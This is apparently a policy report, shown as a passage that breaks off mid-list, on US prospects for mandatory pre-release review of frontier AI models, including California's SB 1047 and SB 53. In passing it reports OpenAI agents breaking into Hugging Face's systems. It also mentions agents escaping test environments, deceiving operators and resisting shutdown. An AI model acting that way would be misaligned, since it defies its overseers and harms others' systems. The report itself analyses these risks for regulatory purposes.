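Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the senators voting, so reluctant Republicans could help by staying away. If ten did, 60 of the remaining 90 votes would be enough, and the Democrats would need only four Republicans to vote with them. This would take 14 cooperative Republicans instead of the 11 needed if everyone voted, but ten of the 14 would never have to vote against the president.

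Abolishing the filibuster, which a Senate majority could do, would help very little before 2029. A bill that Trump vetoes needs 67 Senate votes with or without the filibuster. Abolishing it would matter more if Trump were willing to sign a bill or let one become law without his signature, which happens if he does nothing for ten days, excluding Sundays, while Congress is in session. But then four Republican senators would probably support the bill.

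### Where the Republican votes could come from

Josh Hawley is the obvious first vote, given the bill for compulsory testing that he and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

The next three Republican votes are harder to find. Todd Young of Indiana sponsored a bill in 2026 that would write the government's AI testing centre into law, but the centre would develop only voluntary standards. John Kennedy has promoted a kill switch that companies themselves would control. Ted Cruz and John Thune have negotiated over a federal power to block models, but as part of a bargain that would also override state AI laws. Of these five, only Hawley has sponsored a requirement to submit models. Cruz and Thune have the most influence, and most Democrats now refuse to override state laws. A bill that did so could plausibly get four Republican votes, but it is hard to name 11 Republicans who would vote to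 override a Trump veto on this subject.

Crowell & Moring counted 11 House cosponsors of the FRONTIER Act in mid-November, up from five when Jay Obernolte introduced it in July. This growth is weaker evidence than it might seem that the July attack on Hugging Face won support for the bill. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, recorded in mid-June that all four members who later joined Obernolte and Lori Trahan as sponsors already supported their draft. They include Erin Houchin, the one sponsor who cited the attack in July.

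### What the incoming majority proposes

The most important change may be who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz has chaired it while the Hawley and Blumenthal bill sat there without a vote. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. On 7 October she published a six-point framework for AI, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes in detail.

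Under the framework, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as agents that escape their test environments. Government and private testers would test the models "continuously", and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. An aide suggested having national security experts test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers could look for agents that deceive their operators. The standards would have to deal with open-source models, which the White House left out of its voluntary framework in August. Developers would also have to report safety incidents.

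The framework has no legislative text, and the aide left enforcement to later negotiation, though it could include civil or criminal penalties. Whether it would bring back mandatory review depends on timing. The National Law Review describes audits before release, while *Roll Call* describes continuous testing, with no examination required before release. If the eventual bill requires one, Cantwell will have moved a long way in a single year, since she cosponsored Young's bill on voluntary standards.

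Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the reported changes would require developers to submit models before release, so the revised act would still be a weaker substitute for mandatory review.

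The House SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would make testing before deployment compulsory. Mark Warner's separate proposal of the same name, part of a wider AI framework he published in July, includes testing and would ban software designed to get round AI safety controls. Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no requirement for developers to take part in that testing. Warner may become chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which would give him influence over any scheme that uses the intelligence agencies.

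Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have gone much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems in July, so the bill's reach depends heavily on whether a model has to meet all the criteria or only some of them. The bill's main duty is a prohibition, so it counts as a new proposal under the definitions used here, although the agency could later become a licensing body.

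Several newcomers and allies would add proposals to the list. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency and a ban on recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of it until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, has won a House seat. His proposals include independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them. He will be able to pursue the vetoed idea in Congress, although a new member of a 260-seat majority has little say over which bills move.

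| Proposal | Who examines models | Examination before release? | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's framework | Government and private testers; independent auditors | Accounts differ | Principles only |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Private assessors | Not required | Revision without the Republican co-author |
| House SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Required | Discussion draft |
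| Warner's SAFE AI Act | A process led by NIST | Not settled | Proposal |
| Sanders and Casar's act | An agency yet to be created | Ban and pause instead | Introduced in both chambers |

### Where the proposals conflict

Democrats disagree over licensing. Adam Schiff and Pramila Jayapal have proposed it, while Cantwell and Trahan rely on standards, audits and incident reports, which Republicans find easier to accept. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told an industry conference in September that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Licensing does not have that shared support, and some Democrats would probably oppose it too.

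Democrats also have to consider who would hold the new powers, because any review law that takes effect before 2029 would put Trump's appointees in charge. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the assessors, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models by private letter. Democrats who fear that the administration would use licences to punish companies it dislikes may prefer private auditors, or a law that starts late. The House SAFE AI Act has an 18-month delay, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office.

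Preemption divides lawmakers differently. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her earlier acceptance of a freeze on state laws had angered members of her own party. In June the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Ted Lieu, said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Some Republicans opposed the freeze too. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia was among the 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against it. Cruz still insists that a federal law must address the "patchwork" of state rules.

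Sponsors who need four Republican senators may therefore have to offer a concession that their own side has just rejected. The National Law Review predicts that Democrats will treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, and says preemption through Congress has become far less likely. If so, the bargain that Cruz and Thune were negotiating in September now appeals much less to Democrats, and it is unclear what could replace it.

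Democratic leaders have not decided which committee should handle AI either. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, but he lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not taken a position.

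The choice affects how fast a bill can move. If Obernolte and Trahan had filed their June draft as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11. A single committee with the power to write legislation would avoid that. A select committee that can only hold hearings would give the subject more publicity, but its members would still have to persuade the existing committees to act.

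### Routes that avoid the veto

The best-known route is to attach a review duty to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as a spending bill or the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 after Congress had passed it by large margins, and Congress overrode him within days, the only override of his first term. Republicans who would never defy him over AI alone might vote to override his veto of a bill that covers soldiers' pay.

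Late in 2026, the AI provisions proposed for the defence bill mostly concerned exports of advanced chips, after a scandal at Nvidia. Jeffries and Speaker Mike Johnson both supported adding chip restrictions. Lau and colleagues mention no provision on review before release among the proposals, so the next annual defence bill, late in 2027, is a more realistic vehicle for one. Party leaders can also remove a rider at the last moment, as they did in 2022 with the proposal to review diagnostic tests.

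A budget bill would escape the filibuster, but Trump would still have to sign it. Senate rules also bar provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue from such a bill, which would exclude a plain duty to submit a model. Spending bills are better suited to paying for CAISI's staff and computers. The money would let the government do more with the access companies already give, though it would create no new duty.

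Committee investigations don't need the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, the National Law Review reports, a shorter deadline than the 72 hours in July's FRONTIER Act. The request has no legal force, but the leaders will soon be able to subpoena the records of a company that ignores it.

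A committee can subpoena documents about tests that a company has already run, and perhaps about a model it is preparing to release, but it cannot seriously examine the model itself or delay a release. If a company refuses to comply, prosecution for contempt depends on Trump's Justice Department, and a civil lawsuit can outlast the Congress that brought it. Subpoenas would work most like a duty to notify that applies to a few companies and lasts only as long as the committee chairs remain interested.

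Committees could also ask the administration for its papers, starting with the unpublished August framework for voluntary review. A committee that obtained it could show which models are covered and what happens when a test goes badly. The Senate majority can delay or reject the president's nominees. *Between Two Fires* describes both oversight and confirmation fights as ways Congress hurts a president politically without passing a law.

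States may offer the quickest route to new duties. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, giving them 30 in total and their first majority since 2011, and took full control of government in six more states. Where one party holds both chambers and the governor's office, a bill can become law without a supermajority or Trump's consent. A state's rule can also have effects well beyond its borders, because developers usually release a model nationwide all at once.

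State laws on frontier models have so far mostly required companies to publish plans and report incidents, and there is no sign that the new majorities want to go straight to compulsory testing. Many of the winning candidates promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance instead. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

The White House can pressure states even without a preemption law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate, calling Fiefia's AI transparency bill "unfixable". The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5%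 to 30.5% and will join the Senate himself. A White House letter would presumably have less influence in a state that Democrats have just taken over, although the Justice Department can still sue.

### Reasons to expect little before 2029

Trump's resistance is the biggest obstacle. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy rarely changed while the sitting administration defended it, and Trump's administration still defends current policy despite the Democrats' new majorities.

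AI is also not among the Democrats' top priorities. Their plan for the first 100 days concentrates on the cost of living and oversight of the administration, with early votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Each of those votes will use scarce Senate floor time.

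Time is also short, as the National Law Review predicts that attention will shift quickly to the 2028 presidential race. It says Congress may still be unable to pass comprehensive AI legislation without a major incident. It gives better odds to children's online safety and chip export controls, which already have bipartisan support. AP reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which core ideas could get into a final bill. Cantwell still has to turn six principles into legislative text, and the sponsors of rival bills have to decide whether to support hers.

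Some evidence points the other way. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. Republicans, who have just lost at least 45 House seats, may take such figures more seriously than they did before the election. Nat Purser, who works for a research institute that wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that the next Congress had "real dealmaking potential", partly because states have begun passing their own laws.

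A deal would probably have to start from something Trump has already asked for. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March, which covers child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. That list does not include review of frontier models. Sponsors could add it to a bill that gives the president what he asked for, but the more of his list they accept, the more Democrats they risk losing, and they would need one more Republican senator for each Democratic senator they lost.

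## Check whether the companies still object

Trump put off the May order after people in the technology industry objected, so a review proposal that needs his signature also needs some tolerance from the companies. Their positions have shifted since 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. But a company that calls for such rules may accept a duty to submit its models while opposing any power to stop a release, or it may want a federal law mainly to get rid of state laws.

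### What OpenAI has asked for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would make. Altman said he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. OpenAI risked little by proposing this, because Congress had no licensing bill to pass. Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework four months later.

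On 8 May 2025, Altman told Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI, the *Washington Post* reported. That August, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. jeanne-s, a blogger critical of OpenAI, argues that the company opposed binding rules for years while claiming to want them.

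By June 2026 OpenAI had partly returned to supporting mandatory review. It had proposed the compulsory CAISI evaluation that the Institute for Security and Technology analysed. In OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, CAISI's role was to recommend fixes, "not to approve or block deployments". Developers would publish the findings and their responses. These requirements would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint sets no measure of either. OpenAI also asks Congress in the blueprint to override state laws on the same risks.

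In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before Congress adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems, and did not want them to become a policy on open models. He endorsed four California bills by number but no federal bill by name. He didn't mention overriding state laws, though he cited the blueprint, which still calls for it.

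Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. The phrase suggests that a model would have to pass an evaluation before release, but Lehane used the word "gate" only for OpenAI's own check on its GPT-6 Astra model before wider use inside the company. Based on the available texts, OpenAI supports mandatory testing and opposes licensing.

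NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* calls the September statement a reversal. That is true for the California bills, some of which OpenAI had lobbied against. But the company had already changed its position on federal testing by 2 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems and ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Neither event can explain that change. Anthropic's Mythos model may explain it, or the White House's own plans for review, which officials had briefed OpenAI on about a month earlier.

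The June restrictions probably made a statute look even better to the companies. Executives at frontier companies considered the administration's improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web (2026). In July, Lehane (2026) complained in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* of "an undefined federal process" as well as a patchwork of state laws, and asked for a consistent and repeatable way of testing. OpenAI's position resembles that of drug companies in the 1930s, which wanted a weak law that would settle the matter, but its blueprint contains a review duty that their bill lacked.

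### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic has moved more steadily toward supporting mandatory review. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws and asked for a federal transparency standard, which would require companies to publish information. A year later he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios noted that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

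Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents these as stages, starting with transparency, then independent evaluation, then government authority over deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the plan to aviation regulation and notes that the government could reverse a deployment as well as block one. The draft bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress is more cautious because it leaves the decision to a federal judge. Even so, Anthropic is the only one of these companies that has backed both mandatory testing and a power to stop a model.

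In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the leading laboratories would fund. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has resisted most openly. In an August essay he wrote that slowing a release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*.

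Defenders of an existing policy are seldom divided, but in AI policy two of the leading developers have asked Congress for a change. They disagree over whether the reviewer should be able to stop a release, so their support helps a bill for mandatory testing much more than a licensing bill.

### The money on both sides

Investors have organised against strict rules through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. It planned to support industry-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

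By the end of 2025 its main super PAC had raised over $50 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million, according to Business News Orange County (2026), which reposted a Business Insider article. By mid-2026 the total was nearly $76 million, Inc. (2026) reported.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter oversight, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's lobbying had reached $1.1 million a month by late 2025. A smaller super PAC called Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by 30 June, against a goal of $15 million. Inc. compared Guardrails with Leading the Future, which makes the imbalance look like 100 to one. Adding Anthropic's donation to the Guardrails total reduces the ratio to less than four to one, though none of these figures covers the last months of the campaign.

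OpenAI's employees have given money to both sides. According to an analysis that Inc. cites, people who named the company as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and that Brockman acted in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* replies that Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the network. It adds that people in AI policy circles believe he chose one of its leaders, though that is weaker evidence than a document or a named witness. If Lehane did advise on the network, he had helped create the best-funded group working against strict rules before he wrote OpenAI's call for mandatory ones.

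A company's public position is therefore only part of the evidence. Its executives' donations and its lobbyists' comments on a particular bill may contradict it. Baumgartner and colleagues' evidence suggests that money matters less than many people assume, and in this case rich donors are financing both sides.

### A regulator run by the industry

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms help fund it, and its board includes people from those firms. The SEC supervises it.

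Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in July that the administration was considering a similar body for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Officials expected the body to test advanced models for risks before wide release. In mid-August they presented the plan to Trump and, separately, to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

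Trump then telephoned Zuckerberg. Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian account of Politico's report, dates the call to 17 August. Mint's account places it only in that week, which is safer. Politico had two anonymous sources for the call. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change course, but wanted the regulator's appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach. Both could be true, since an opponent who expects to lose may try to influence the appointments.

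*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early September the White House was also considering a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. No American law requires studios to have their films rated, but they do it because most cinemas expect a rating. AI has no equally obvious gatekeeper, though the federal government could partly fill the role as a customer. OpenAI's blueprint suggests barring agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation.

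Constantin is right that the industry would run both schemes, but that doesn't mean companies would be free to leave them. Federal law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. If Congress required developers to join an AI body that examined models before release, review would be mandatory, even though the companies paid for it. A ratings scheme would be a voluntary framework if the law didn't require developers to take part.

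The FINRA plan had two large gaps. FINRA polices how brokers behave and seldom approves new investment products before sale, so its methods are a poor guide to examining models. Fortune noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate to self-regulators, but that power concerns securities, so a body that could compel AI developers would almost certainly need a new statute.

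### The accord and Clayton's task force

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors.

The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it as a contract or a statute. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that deceives customers about its practices, so a signatory would run some legal risk by lying about its audit but very little by openly withdrawing.

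None of the reported commitments requires a company to give the government a model, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord is therefore a weaker substitute for mandatory review. It is also further from review before release than Trump's June order, which at least invites companies to lend the government a model. The accord fits OpenAI's requests better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic wants a public authority that can act on a bad result.

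On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head what he called a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. In his present post he also helps coordinate the NSA, which decides which models the June order covers. His background suits either a self-regulator or a larger role for the intelligence agencies, but it isn't a clear sign of what he will choose.

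In late October, the task force was still shaping the government's relations with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had just proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models. The proposal is aimed at the same worry about self-improving systems that Lehane raised in September.

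### Do binding reviews always come back voluntary?

According to Constantin's headline, every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary. Constantin describes this as a documented pattern that follows contact with industry. The article appeared on 4 September, before the accord and the autumn bills. The table compares the claim with the main federal cases before that date.

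| Proposal or measure | Binding review at first? | What followed | Part played by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | Yes, licensing | A bill for mandatory evaluation without a licence, 2025 | Unknown |
| Biden's order, 2023 | No, a duty to report | Revoked; voluntary agreements continued | Trump had campaigned on revoking it |
| Mandatory version floated in spring 2026 | Apparently | Voluntary order | Officials briefed three developers |
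| Draft order of 21 May 2026 | No, voluntary | Signed with a shorter access period | Objections delayed the signing |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Binding, for one company | Lifted after Anthropic changed its product | Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm |
| FINRA-style body, summer 2026 | Unclear | Still under review in early September | Zuckerberg raised concerns |

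Only the mandatory version of spring 2026 clearly fits, and its text isn't public. The better-known May draft was already voluntary before anybody objected. Semafor reported that the draft would have created no official licensing regime and that OpenAI supported it. The objectors won a delay and a shorter access period.

The proposals from Congress contradict the claim that binding review has become voluntary. The 2025 evaluation bill dropped the licence but kept review mandatory, and the bills that followed in late 2026 would also bind developers. None of them has passed, so it would be fairer to say that binding review has failed to become law.

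Under Biden, too, a binding requirement followed close contact with industry. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including outside testing before release. Three months later, Biden's order required the largest developers to report their test results, which was a lighter duty than review.

The export-control directive is the strongest evidence that contact with industry doesn't always weaken a measure. According to The Next Web, Commerce acted after Amazon's chief executive took security concerns to Bessent. The directive shows that a complaint from one company can lead the government to compel another. But it created no standing review, so it isn't evidence that a rejected review proposal can return in binding form.

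A narrower version of the claim holds. Since January 2025, the White House has adopted no mandatory general review of AI models, and industry objections have delayed or softened at least one plan. That record is useful for predicting what an executive order or White House plan will look like when it returns, but it is little help in predicting a bill in a Congress that Democrats control.

### How good the objections are

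The objectors' most common complaint is delay. According to Fortune, David Sacks raised it with Trump in May and also feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice. A 30-day examination adds little delay if it overlaps with a company's own testing, but more if the reviewer wants the finished model and the company has to wait. OpenAI's blueprint would limit the delay by letting the developer release after a deadline, but an understaffed reviewer may then miss the problems it was set up to find.

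Competition with China makes delay more serious. Losing a month on each model matters if Chinese developers are a few months behind, but it matters much less if they are further behind or if American developers would have spent the month testing anyway. Lehane answers that being ahead is of little use if customers and governments don't trust the technology enough to adopt it. That is a reasonable argument for some safeguards, but it doesn't show that compulsory review is the least burdensome way to earn trust.

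The complaint about vague standards is well founded. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", though its rules on evaluation and liability depend on the term. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. In 2022 Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials had not settled which incidents count. If Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests existed, companies would be subject to neither until the tests were ready.

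Government testing also needs competent staff. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, writes that senior officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. The rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. Tom's Hardware reports that Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, have called on Congress to require third-party audits of developers' safety claims. Supporters of government testing would need to fund staff as well as pass a law, and a sceptical administration could weaken the review by leaving posts empty.

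Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wants rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Bills with high thresholds partly address this, because they target the largest developers and leave most start-ups alone. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a growing company would still have to pay for audits and evaluations just as it reached the frontier. It also warns that a regulator which keeps updating its standards will be open to influence from the most technically capable firms. That risk would be greater if those firms funded the regulator.

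Officials can misuse approval too. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after their quarrel over military uses, a federal judge called the decision "Orwellian", though an appeals court refused to lift the designation. Officials made that decision and imposed the June export controls without a review law, using powers they already had. A review law could give them another power to misuse, or it could hold them to published criteria and fixed deadlines and let courts review their decisions. Companies that saw the June controls up close have reason to care about those limits, as do Democrats who distrust Trump's appointees, so the limits are among the parts of a returning bill most likely to attract support from both.

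## Compare the returned text with the rejected one

When companies stop opposing a proposal, its sponsor may have removed the parts they disliked. Comparing the rejected and returned texts clause by clause shows whether that happened. California is the best case to study because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, and every version of both bills is public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

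### How SB 1047 changed before the veto

Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dates from 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and others likely to perform as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could do so made a "positive safety determination" and certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The model was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

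A developer that couldn't rule out catastrophic misuse of a model had to write a safety protocol, guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and test it after training. The developer could not train or release the model while there was an unreasonable risk of such misuse.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected early, arguing that nobody could be certain enough to sign such a certificate and that the penalties, which included deleting the model, were too harsh (CalChamber, 2024). In mid-2024, *SB 1047*, an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed dropping the exemption for certified models and adding independent audits from 2028.

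The legislature last amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), so the August text is the one Newsom vetoed. Most of the August changes addressed business objections. They removed the Frontier Model Division and had a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approve rules and guidance instead. Company officers would still sign a statement of compliance, but no longer under penalty of perjury. Earlier versions let a court order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, as Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July. The August text no longer listed those orders, but a court could still issue an injunction or grant any other relief it thought appropriate.

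The August text made the bill stricter in one way, by starting the yearly audits in 2026. The previous version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, started them in 2028.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the original bill with the vetoed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and with the signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as amended in August 2024 and vetoed | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
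|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Duties before release | Test for hazardous capabilities; no training or release while an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a safety protocol before training; test and add safeguards before use; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, and a risk report before or at release |
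| Shutdown capability | Required unless the developer certifies the model as safe | Required | None |
| Audits | Third parties "as appropriate" | Yearly and independent, from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Frontier Model Division | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
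| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages, shutdown or deletion | Attorney general can seek damages, punitive damages and injunctions | Attorney general can seek fines only |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| State's role | New office issues guidance and receives certificates | New board approves thresholds, audit rules and guidance | Agencies collect reports and recommend new definitions |

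Neither SB 1047 as vetoed nor SB 53 required government approval before release. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly reported that SB 1047 would have made developers submit safety plans to the attorney general, but the attorney general could not have rejected a plan. Developers would have tested their own models and had up to 30 days after release to send the state their first statement of compliance. They would have been audited once a year, whether or not a release was due.

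SB 1047 was therefore not mandatory review in the sense used here. Its main provision would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the attorney general would have enforced the ban in court. SB 53 has no such ban, so a developer may release a model it considers dangerous if it publishes the required report and follows its own framework.

The penalties are harder to compare than they look in the table. SB 1047's maximum fine for the least expensive model it covered, which cost $100 million in computing, was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million regardless of the model's cost. But SB 1047 reserved those fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas a developer can be fined under SB 53 for failing to publish a document.

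Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. They must publish their risk reports by the day of release, which is earlier than SB 1047's statement of compliance was due.

The change in incident reporting matters more than the longer deadline. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report events that clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe, including the escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, but SB 53 probably did not require one unless the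 agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

### From the veto to SB 53

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He accepted state regulation in principle, writing that California might well have to act alone, and he agreed with Wiener that it couldn't wait for a major catastrophe.

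Supporters of the bill did not treat the veto as an invitation to try again. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had given up the country's most promising chance of responsible guardrails. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback and that Newsom was bringing in experts to help design workable rules.

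Those experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, quotes the group's June 2025 report at length. The group wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and it cited tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about cancer. It recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, better protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation. It also advised legislators to keep the power to change the thresholds.

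SB 53 started in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047. After the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 and the experts reported, Wiener added the disclosure duties. An Assembly version from that summer, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves, still required independent audits from 2030.

On 5 September, less than a week before the hearing, amendments made the bill much lighter. According to the committee's analysis, they:

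- struck out the audits
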